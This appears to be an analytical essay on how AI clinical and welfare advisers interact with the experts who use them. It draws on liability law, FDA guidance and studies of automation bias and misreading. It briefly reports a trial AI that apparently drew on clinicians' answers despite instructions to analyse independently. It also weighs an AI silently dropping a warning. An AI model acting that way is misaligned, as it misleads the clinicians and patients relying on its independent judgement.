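# How an AI adviser should act when the expert it advises may misread it

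## The learned intermediary and the AI adviser

Many AI systems advise one person about another. Hospital software flags a dangerous prescription to the physician who wrote it. A lender's model scores an applicant for a loan officer, and a child-welfare tool ranks a report of neglect for the caseworker who decides whether to visit. In this section, the expert is the professional who reads the advice and makes the decision. The affected person is the patient, applicant or family member who bears the consequences and usually never sees the software's output.

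The expert may give the advice too little weight or too much, or may misunderstand it. Each of these is a misreading, in which the expert believes or does something she would not have if she had properly understood the advice and its reliability. Sometimes an AI adviser can foresee a misreading, and it could then defer to the expert, state its confidence differently, reword the message, warn again, or take the concern to someone else. A bad choice among these can hurt the affected person just as bad advice can.

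The American Medical Association found that the share of physicians using AI in practice rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 81 percent in 2026, according to *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, a review of how to test cancer software. These figures include the use of AI for scheduling and documentation as well as clinical advice.

### The rule for drug warnings

American courts have dealt for decades with a similar problem, in which a drug company takes the place of the AI. A company that sells a dangerous product must ordinarily warn the people who will use it, but under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn patients by giving the prescriber an adequate warning. A learned intermediary is a professional who stands between the source of information and the person it affects, and whose job is to understand and apply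 the information.

The exception rests on three assumptions about the prescribing physician. The first is that the physician understands the warning, which most lay readers would not. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called prescription drugs "esoteric in formula and varied in effect". The second is that the physician knows the patient and can therefore turn a general statement of risk into a decision about one person. The third is that the physician tells the patient what matters. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), the California Supreme Court quotes the standard commentary, under which the duty to inform the patient passes to the physician once the manufacturer has warned the physician. *A New Intermediary*, a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, lists much the same premises and discusses how well they fit once AI takes part in medical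 decisions.

Courts also justify the rule as a way to protect the relationship between physician and patient. Bexis (2026), writing on a blog by lawyers who defend drug companies, points out that this was Washington State's main reason for adopting it. This reason would still hold even if prescribers were shown to misread warnings fairly often. It also weighs against any adviser, human or machine, that would bypass the physician.

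The facts of *Reyes* show where the exception stops. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of oral polio vaccine. About two weeks later the child fell ill with polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. Wyeth had packed a circular about the danger with every vial, and the nurse had read it. But the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to parents, and no physician was present to weigh the danger. The Fifth Circuit accepted the general rule but still held Wyeth liable. A Wyeth witness had testified that the industry knew most people got this vaccine in mass programmes or in county clinics like the one in Mission. The company therefore had reason to know that nobody would make an individual medical judgement, so it had to warn the parents or see that someone else did.

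Section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of US law, contains both parts of that ruling. The maker must give reasonable warnings to the health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk, and to the patient when the maker "knows or has reason to know" that the providers will not be in that position. So the maker's duty depends partly on what it can foresee about the intermediary. Neither *Reyes* nor section 6(d), on its plain wording, settles the harder case of a qualified physician who is present, reads the warning and misunderstands it.

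### Whether the premises hold for AI

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) distinguishes two routes by which AI advice reaches a patient. In the first, software in the health record flags drug interactions or suggests doses, and a physician decides before anything reaches the patient. The learned intermediary doctrine may still protect the developer there from a claim that it failed to warn. In the second, a chatbot advises the patient directly. With no clinician in between, the reason for protecting the developer no longer applies, and the courts have not yet settled which theory of liability applies instead.

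An expert can misread the AI's advice only when it goes to the clinician rather than directly to the patient. But the advice patients get directly can affect the advice their clinicians get. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults that Etkin and Joralemon cite, 21.5 percent had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medications because of what it told them. A patient may therefore have stopped a drug, without telling the hospital, that its software still lists as current. Etkin and Joralemon want physicians to ask about this at intake. The answer may give the physician information that the software lacks.

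The assumption that the intermediary understands the product is doubtful even when the intermediary is a clinician. A physician who reads that a drug causes bleeding in kidney patients can connect the statement with what she learned in training. She has much less to connect with a score from a system whose reasoning nobody can show her. Etkin and Joralemon report that scholars doubt whether a physician can meaningfully act as intermediary for such a system, citing Tschider's *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* (2025). Tschider, who is mostly concerned with what happens in court, argues that judges who rely on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and on the physician's expertise will more often deny injured patients compensation, while the FDA's methods may do little to make injury less likely. A patient could then be injured because the physician was unable to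 assess the device, and be denied compensation because the court presumed that she could.

Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, rejects the analogy outright. The doctrine presumes that the clinician is well placed to check. Xu argues that when a language model writes a fluent justification around an invented source, the developer is better placed than a busy clinician to catch the failure.

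Some legislators would still extend the protection to AI developers. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025). It would make AI developers immune from civil suits over errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client, provided that the developer publishes the system's specifications and documents its known limits and failure modes. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science bills, lists no action after the introduction. The bill defines a learned professional as, among other things, someone who "exercises independent professional judgment" when using such tools, so it assumes the disputed premise that professionals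 judge independently of the AI's advice.

### What the FDA expects of the clinician

The FDA's regulation of decision-support software rests on a similar premise. Under a 2016 law, this software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the fourth: the maker must intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she relies primarily on her own judgement. The nonbinding guidance, issued in January, recommends that the maker describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it rests on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should give relevant details and point out gaps, such as missing or corrupted inputs.

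The FDA thus assumes that a clinician with the right background information and enough time can judge whether a recommendation suits her patient. Software for a critical, time-sensitive task cannot meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. For other tasks, the FDA keeps the assumption and looks mainly at what the maker intends and provides. It says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing, so a product could meet the criterion without anyone having measured how often clinicians carry out the review. The European Union and the World Health Organization also recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to the BMJ (2026).

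Xu gives three reasons why language models fail the requirement. First, a model bases its answer on a mass of internal probabilities that no clinician can inspect, and any explanation it writes afterwards is just more output. Second, the sources it cites may be invented, or real but not support the claim. Third, the usual display shows one confident recommendation and hides the uncertainty behind it.

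This seems right about explanations, but a physician does not need to see inside a model to check its advice. In Xu's own example, a hospital model recommends the standard 5 mg dose of apixaban, a drug against clotting, for a patient aged 82 who weighs 58 kg and has a serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) of 1.7 mg/dL. The prescribing information calls for half that dose when a patient meets at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three. The model supports the standard dose with a guideline it has invented, the hurried physician approves, and the patient bleeds severely. A physician with the prescribing information open would have caught the error in a minute or so. She could not check a prediction that this patient has a 12 percent chance of bleeding in the same way, because no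 published table gives the figure for this patient. Independent review is realistic when an outside rule exists, but much less so when the advice is a learned estimate.

Limited time and training further restrict clinicians' ability to oversee medical AI. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that physicians are poorly prepared for the oversight that regulators and hospitals leave to them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises his evidence that clinicians often fail to spot flawed or biased models, even with explanatory tools designed to expose the flaws. Price would give clinicians narrower, clearly defined duties for now. In the longer run, he would have regulators test medical AI on the assumption that clinicians will provide little oversight.

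### Who pays, and what to say

Most of this argument is about who pays after a patient has been harmed, and so is the question of whether a physician may be negligent for rejecting AI advice. How the adviser should speak and act beforehand, when it can foresee a misreading, is a separate question that can remain unanswered even when the law is satisfied.

In Texas, a prescription-drug warning is adequate as a matter of law if it specifically mentions the circumstances the patient complains of, a rule that the Fifth Circuit restated in a later case. It does not matter under this rule whether the physician noticed the sentence, or whether she took "may cause bleeding" to mean one patient in ten or one in ten thousand. *Reyes* adds a presumption that people read adequate warnings and act on them. This helped the Reyes family, who had received no warning, but it favours the maker where an adequate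 warning exists. A prescriber who admits that she never read the warning can also defeat the patient's claim, on the reasoning that better wording would have changed nothing. *Himes* relaxed the causation requirement in California. As Xu describes the holding, a patient may now win by showing that the physician would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment, without proving that the warning would have changed the prescription.

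Courts need presumptions of this sort because testimony about what someone would have done is, as the judges in *Reyes* put it, speculative. A drug company prints one leaflet for thousands of prescribers and seldom learns how any of them understood it. An AI adviser writes to one physician about one patient, can choose its words each time, and often has access to the order she then signs, so it can foresee and avoid more of what goes wrong. But a developer who thinks mainly of lawsuits has reason to make the AI mention every conceivable risk. Such a warning would satisfy a test like the Texas one, but it could still fail to inform the physician because the one risk that mattered was buried among the others.

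### The anticoagulant case

In a hypothetical case, a physician orders a full dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, for a patient with failing kidneys. The kidneys help clear the drug, so it builds up in the patient's blood. An AI in the hospital's ordering system reviews the order and estimates a 12 percent risk of a serious bleed, compared with 3 percent on a reduced dose. The physician may know of a clotting risk that isn't in the record. The patient doesn't see the estimates or the AI's message to the physician.

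On these figures, the full dose causes nine extra serious bleeds per hundred such patients. If a serious clot is about as bad as a serious bleed, the full dose is still the better choice when it prevents more than nine clots per hundred. It presumably would not prevent that many for most patients with this record, but the AI cannot tell whether this patient is an exception.

An AI is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its statements are true. If a calibrated AI assigns 100 patients a 12 percent risk of bleeding on the full dose, about 12 of them will bleed on it. The figure can still be a poor guide to the dose, because it leaves out the risk of clots.

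Private information means relevant facts that the expert has and the AI lacks. For example, the patient may have told the physician this morning about a lung clot that a hospital abroad treated last year, but nobody has entered it in the record. The FDA allows for this in its guidance by expecting the clinician to combine a recommendation with other facts she knows.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking. Here the physician would cut the dose because the recommendation is on the screen, without considering the clot she heard about an hour earlier. The FDA also counts omissions, such as when a clinician fails to act because no alert appeared.

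There is some field evidence that clinicians sometimes accept AI recommendations uncritically, but it is hard to interpret. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that used a language model inside their medical records in 2024. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. In 118 encounters, the tool also removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first notes. Records like these cannot show whether a clinician failed to check a recommendation or checked it and judged wrongly.

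The AI has reason to hold back because the physician may be right based on private information that isn't in the record, but automation bias is a reason for it to distrust easy agreement. If she signs the full dose anyway, the AI can't tell from the unchanged order whether she weighed the unrecorded clot against the bleed or clicked past the figure without taking it in.

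## Misreading and justified disagreement

An expert has misread advice if she would have believed or done something different had she understood it and known how reliable it was. This test changes only her understanding of the advice, not what she knows about the patient or how bad she thinks each possible harm would be. If the physician would still have ordered the full dose of anticoagulant with a full understanding of the advice, the order is not a misreading, even though the AI's figures favour the reduced dose.

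Experts can misread what advice says or misjudge how reliable it is. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Kano, Nigeria, that included a clear case of misreading. A large language model (LLM) advised a health worker to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test from the care plan and left the malaria drug in. The patient did test positive. A physician examined and treated every patient in the trial separately, so the mistake affected nobody's care.

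Mistakes about reliability are harder to spot, because an expert can repeat the advice word for word and still give it the wrong weight.

### Four explanations for one override

In the anticoagulant case, the AI estimates nine extra serious bleeds per hundred such patients on the full dose, and the physician approves the full dose anyway. There are several quite different possible explanations for that decision.

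She may know that a hospital abroad treated the patient for a lung clot last year. She accepts the AI's estimate but expects the full dose to prevent about 14 clots per hundred patients with that history. If a clot is about as bad as a bleed, she is right to keep the dose, and understanding the advice better would not change her decision.

Without the old clot, the clinician expects the full dose to prevent only four clots per hundred patients. But she assumes the software gives an alarming number for every frail patient, so she privately estimates only two or three extra bleeds per hundred. She would have cut the dose if she had known the software's estimate was calibrated. This is a misreading, and it exposes patients like this one to about five extra serious events per hundred.

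She may also understand the figures but weigh the harms differently. Suppose she expects the full dose to prevent six clots per hundred patients and considers a clot twice as bad as a bleed, perhaps because the patient has told her that he fears a stroke most. Six clots then count as much as twelve bleeds, so she prefers the full dose. One can dispute how she weighs the harms, but she has read the advice correctly.

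The expert may also be right to reject the advice. For example, the AI's estimate may rest on a kidney test taken during a dehydrating illness three weeks ago, while this morning's result, which has not reached the record, is nearly normal. She then rejects the estimate because she understands how unreliable it is.

The explanations can overlap. The new kidney result is both private information and a reason to distrust the estimate. A physician who knows about the old clot but never reads the AI's message is mistaken about the risk of bleeding, but she would give the same order if corrected, so her misreading affects her belief and not her order.

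Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use a model that keeps these explanations apart. An expert has to decide whether a condition is present, and after reading the advice her belief is:

log(odds that the condition is present) = *b* × *A* + *d* × *H*

Here *H* is the log odds she would assign from her own information. *A* is the strength of the AI's evidence beyond what she already knows, measured as the log of the ratio of the probability of the AI's output if the condition is present to its probability if the condition is absent. For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* both equal one. The expert then acts if the odds exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a missed case.

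In this model, *H* includes the expert's private information, and the ratio of costs reflects her values. When the advice carries little information, *A* is close to zero and she is right to ignore the advice. A misreading is an error in the weight *b* or in how she works out *A*. The AI observes only whether she acted, and many combinations of information, values and error lead to the same act. To distinguish these causes, Agarwal and colleagues needed each expert's stated probability for the same case with and without the AI's prediction, plus an independent judgement of the right answer. An ordering system normally has none of these when the physician signs the order.

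### Too little weight, or too much

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They treated the average judgement of five chest specialists as the correct answer. The study first circulated in 2023 and used an image classifier from 2019, so its accuracy figures are out of date, but its measurements of how experts combine advice with their own evidence are still useful.

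The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3 percent, but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4 percent. An ideal combination of their judgement and the AI's predictions would have outperformed 86 percent of them.

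In the model that fits these data best, the radiologists under-weight the AI, with *b* smaller than *d*. Suppose the AI's output should multiply a radiologist's odds by nine, taking her from even odds to 90 percent. If *b* is one half, she multiplies her odds by three instead and ends at 75 percent. One possible cause is overconfidence in her own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues show that when under-weighting is an expert's only error, advice changes her decision only if it would also have changed an ideal reader's. She therefore misses some of the benefit of the advice but is never worse off for having seen it.

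But an expert may not have a single fixed weight. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from 377 US residents, who judged from photographs whether people were over 21, received a one-line AI recommendation and then judged again. Participants who were nearly certain hardly moved when the AI agreed with them, but when it contradicted them they moved more than people with middling beliefs did. A weighted formula like the one above predicts the smallest shifts near certainty, and it fitted the data worse than rules under which people move part of the way towards a belief consistent with the recommendation. The pattern was the same whether or not participants had received the AI's accuracy figures. These were lay people looking at faces, so the result may not carry over to physicians. If it does, an adviser would be wrong to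 assume that a hesitant reader is the easiest to move.

Evidence that experts give AI advice too much weight comes from experiments with deliberately wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms and the AI suggested a wrong category for 12 of them. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

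A fall of this kind can happen without over-weighting, since an AI that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes lead even an ideal reader into an error. But this AI was wrong in 30 percent of cases, and the very experienced readers could judge most of these mammograms correctly without it. Many of them would presumably have kept their own rating had they known the AI's error rate, so their errors count as misreadings under the definition. It is less clear whether the advice misled them because it came from an AI. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the experimenters labelled some of it as AI output. Inaccurate advice lowered physicians' accuracy whichever label it carried.

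Radiologists thus appeared to give AI too little weight in one experiment and far too much in another. But Agarwal and colleagues estimated an average weight across ordinary cases, while Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happens when the advice is wrong. An expert who usually gives good advice too little weight can still defer to a bad suggestion, so an AI that assumed either bias in its reader would often push her in the wrong direction.

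### Counting the same evidence twice

A radiologist and an AI that look at the same X-ray share evidence, so their opinions are not independent. Suppose a shadow raises the radiologist's confidence in pneumonia from 50 to 80 percent, and the AI, relying on the same shadow, also reports 80 percent. She has learned almost nothing new and should stay near 80 percent. If she treats the report as separate evidence, she multiplies her odds of four to one by four again and gets sixteen to one, or about 94 percent.

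The model that best fit the radiology experiment includes both this error and under-weighting. This error matters more because it can make decisions worse than having no advice. Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI's predictions helped radiologists who were uncertain but hurt those who were already confident that a condition was absent. Predictions in the middle range also did harm. They conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

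Later theory supports the point that good information can worsen decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that for some combinations of AI accuracy and shared evidence, showing the human an informative prediction makes their decisions strictly worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) also accounts for the human's trust in the AI, and derives when the human and AI together outperform either alone, when the advice makes the human perform worse, and when automation performs best.

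People also double-count evidence when two outputs of one AI agree. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars whether asking prices were reasonable. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict, and half also saw two partial verdicts, one from the photographs and one from the specifications. Both partial verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in each. The experimenters chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed, so agreement was no sign that it was right. Yet when participants could see that the partial verdicts agreed, they followed correct advice more often (80.0 percent against 70.8) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0 percent against 37.5). Seeing the partial verdicts disagree had no effect.

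The overlap can also start on the AI's side. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic trial in which some clinicians pasted their own answers into the system before it gave its opinion. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that it sometimes drew on the clinician's answers. A clinician may then take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when it partly reflects her own opinion.

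### A citation taken as proof

Citations are meant to let an expert check an answer against its source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines how physicians use them. The system in the study, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with links to the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

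The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent after they saw CORA's answers. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

An average like this mixes the ability to take good advice with the ability to resist bad advice. Chanda and colleagues separate the two with measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of decisions in which the physician switched to the AI's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which she kept her own answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. An expert who always knew whom to believe would score 100 percent on both, while one who always deferred to the AI would score 100 percent on the first and zero on the second.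 The physicians scored 64.3 and 64.6 percent, so they could tell good advice from bad to some degree.

The scores look very different once the decisions are split by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported the AI's answer:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice (relative AI reliance) | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
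| Resisted wrong advice (relative self-reliance) | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer almost always kept their own answer, but those who thought they saw support gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The figures for resistance rest on only 23 and 25 decisions. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 17 to 53 percent with perceived support and from 79 to 100 percent without it, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The experimenters also did not assign support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, and those who already half believed it may have read its sources generously. Wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have come from harder questions, on which physicians were less sure of themselves. The study had no group that saw answers without citations and no group that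 simply reconsidered the question, so the overall gain in accuracy may not be due to the citations, and some of it may not be due to the AI at all.

Physicians also should not have trusted supported answers less, because perceived support was a good sign that the AI was right. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when a majority saw support and 65.8 percent otherwise. In the table, where a citation seemed to support the AI and only one party was right, the AI was right in 121 decisions and the physician in 23. A physician who always switched would have been correct in 84 percent of these decisions, while the physicians ended up correct in 70 percent. Even without apparent support, always switching would have produced 50 correct answers out of 75, compared with the physicians' 40. Altogether, they rejected correct advice 61 times and switched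 from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 17 times.

So a physician who knew CORA's record exactly might have made some of those 17 switches too, which means that not all of them were misreadings of the system's reliability. These physicians usually misread the source. Chanda and colleagues point out that no passage could truly have supported a wrong answer. But a passage about the right disease and drug can look like proof without containing the fact that decides the question. The researchers regard giving up a correct answer as the more dangerous kind of error, and they blame the display more than the physicians.

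Explanations have a similar record. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the explanations helped people catch wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

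### Moving to a neighbouring option

Experts often do something between accepting advice and rejecting it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested this with 228 US critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating it means deciding how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The physicians chose a plan from a grid of 14 to 16 options in up to six difficult cases. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every option.

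The AI had done well overall in a test on the records of 6,928 earlier patients, but it was weak on complex cases like these. A physician who always followed its single recommended treatment would have chosen an optimal plan 31.8 percent of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal plan 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent for physicians without advice. The difference between 56.3 and 47.1 percent could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

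Some of the physicians' behavior looks like over-weighting. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8 percent of decisions, against 8.0 percent for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. But their use of adjacent plans, which matched the recommendation on either fluids or vasopressors and differed by one step on the other, varied with the quality of the advice. The share choosing an adjacent plan fell from 48.7 to 21.3 percent when the advice was good and rose from 25.5 to 38.8 percent when it was poor. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were optimal far more often than plans further away.

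Sivaraman and colleagues think that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient and then adapt the plan. If so, a physician who settles on a neighbouring option has used the advice well, and the AI would be wrong to treat her choice as a misunderstanding. There is little direct evidence for this reconsideration, since only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder. With only six cases, the result may also depend on where the best plan lay. If it was often next to the poor recommendation, some physicians would have chosen it just by moving towards the advice without thinking.

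A compromise is a misreading only when the expert moves toward an option just because the AI named it. The other displays produced something closer to that. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose the listed plans more often, with no significant difference between good and poor lists. Those who saw options to avoid avoided the listed plans even when one of them was a good treatment.

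### Better than the expert, or better than the AI

The same results from a trial of experts working with AI can support opposite conclusions, because some trials compare the team with the expert alone and others with the AI alone. In the dermatology study, physicians with CORA beat physicians without it by almost 12 points. But the published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5 percent of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better by copying it.

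The best-known pessimistic result comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled 106 experiments in 2024. As Mishra and colleagues summarise it, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. This is a strict comparison, and AI advice could still have helped the people who received it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a similar analysis in health care, in which Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, likewise found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently outperform the LLM alone.

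Individual trials show how much the workflow and the task matter. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to an LLM. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, access made no significant difference, although the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues tried to close that gap, using the same cases and scoring. Their custom version of GPT-4 compared its own diagnoses with the clinician's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on both. Seventy US physicians used it, some before forming their own opinion and some after. Both groups scored significantly better than clinicians using conventional resources, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The scores for conventional resources came from the second group's answers before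 it consulted the AI, not from a separate control group.

In a later kidney-disease trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, the AI helped clinicians a great deal, but they still scored almost 20 points lower than the AI.

| Trial | Expert alone | Expert with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 16 points above expert alone |
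| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% (90% in the abstract) |
| Nephrology trial | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (from the counts) |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, single recommendation | 47.1% | 56.3% | 31.8% |

The rows use different tasks and scores, so results can only be compared within a row. In every row, experts did at least slightly better with the AI than without it, though the difference was not always significant. With its help, they still scored below the AI alone wherever it was stronger than they were, but well above it in the sepsis study, where it was weaker. Experts seem to outperform a weak adviser, but they don't seem to get the full benefit of a strong one.

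Misreadings probably account for a larger share of overrides in these trials than in practice. The trials used written cases, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues the clinicians pasted the full case into the AI, so it had every fact about the patient that they had. This design rules out the best reason for overriding the AI, which is that the clinician knows something it doesn't, such as that a hospital abroad treated the patient for a clot last year.

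The trial in Kano, by Abaluck and colleagues, came closer to ordinary care. It covered 660 patient visits at two outpatient clinics. Community health workers examined real patients, drafted care plans, and revised them after receiving an LLM's comments. An on-site physician then saw each patient independently and judged the two versions without knowing which was which. The trial compared health workers' plans before and after advice and did not test the AI alone.

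In 95 percent of encounters, the health workers reported that the tool helped them provide better care. They changed prescriptions in 54 percent of cases. But the on-site physicians saw little or no improvement. They found some error in 64 percent of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

One reason is that the health workers could barely tell good advice from bad. They followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations. The reported averages imply that they accepted 37 percent of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's, and 34 percent of those that would have taken it further away. Per patient, they ignored about 1.2 recommendations of the first kind and accepted about 0.4 of the second, so ignoring helpful advice was the more common mistake. The advice was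 also partly at fault, since only 53 percent of the recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's.

Better decisions may not improve patients' health either, at least not quickly. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes.

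The number of misreadings in the Kano trial also depends on who judges them. Academic physicians reviewed the written notes for 59 patients, chosen because the on-site physician had rated the first plan as especially harmful or the two plans as very different. These reviewers thought the LLM's advice had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had treated the same patients saw a drop of less than 4 points, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM often recommended treatment. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic reviewers may have known more about the long-term risks. Or the treating physicians may have judged, after talking to the patient, that the extra treatment was not a priority or would not work. A health worker who ignored such a recommendation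 gave good advice too little weight if the reviewers are right, but her patient may have lost nothing if the treating physicians are.

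## Deference to the expert's judgement

When an expert rejects the AI's advice, deferring to her can mean three things. The AI can leave the decision to her, change its own estimate because she disagrees, or stop mentioning the disagreement.

Suppose the physician in the anticoagulant case has read that the full dose carries a 12 percent risk of a serious bleed, and signs the order anyway. An AI that leaves the decision to her lets the order through. It might also lower its estimate to 8 percent, or drop the warning from the patient's summary, so the pharmacist never sees it. The reasons for leaving her the decision don't support changing the estimate or dropping the warning, though people often assume the three go together.

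The physician's authority comes from her role. She would have it even when she was tired and mistaken, so it is no evidence of how likely the patient is to bleed. If an AI lowered its estimate out of respect for her authority, the estimate would no longer be calibrated, and the pharmacist and the night team would work from the wrong number. Her disagreement can still be evidence, because she may know something the AI does not.

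Her authority doesn't mean the AI should stay silent either. If it still estimates 12 percent but drops the subject, she may think it now agrees with her, and then make her decision believing she has more support than she does.

An AI that keeps voicing its opinion may not really be leaving her the decision, since a fluent and tireless adviser can wear people down. That concern applies much less to an AI that states its disagreement once, clearly, and then processes the order. The AI may also have good reason to say no more once she has understood the warning, simply because it has nothing to add.

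### Four reasons to defer

The usual argument for deference has four premises: the expert has private information, she is accountable for the outcome, her profession entitles her to use her own judgement, and the AI may be wrong.

A software fault at a child-welfare hotline produced unusual field evidence on the first premise. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its call workers a tool that used administrative records to score each report of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The workers decided whether to send an investigator. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. But the county's system sometimes fed the tool wrong inputs, many of them false zeros, so some displayed scores were too high or too low.

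De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. The workers investigated 66 percent of all reports the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since the agency provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

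So the workers knew things that the displayed score did not reflect. But they still followed a mistaken mandatory label more often than not, and below the highest band of scores they showed no clear ability to spot scores that were too high. Much of what they knew was also in the county's database. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still consult the raw records and had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. Workers who have always had a score might catch fewer errors. The study supports leaving the decision to an expert who has her own access to the facts, though it gives less reason to assume that any particular override rests on those facts.

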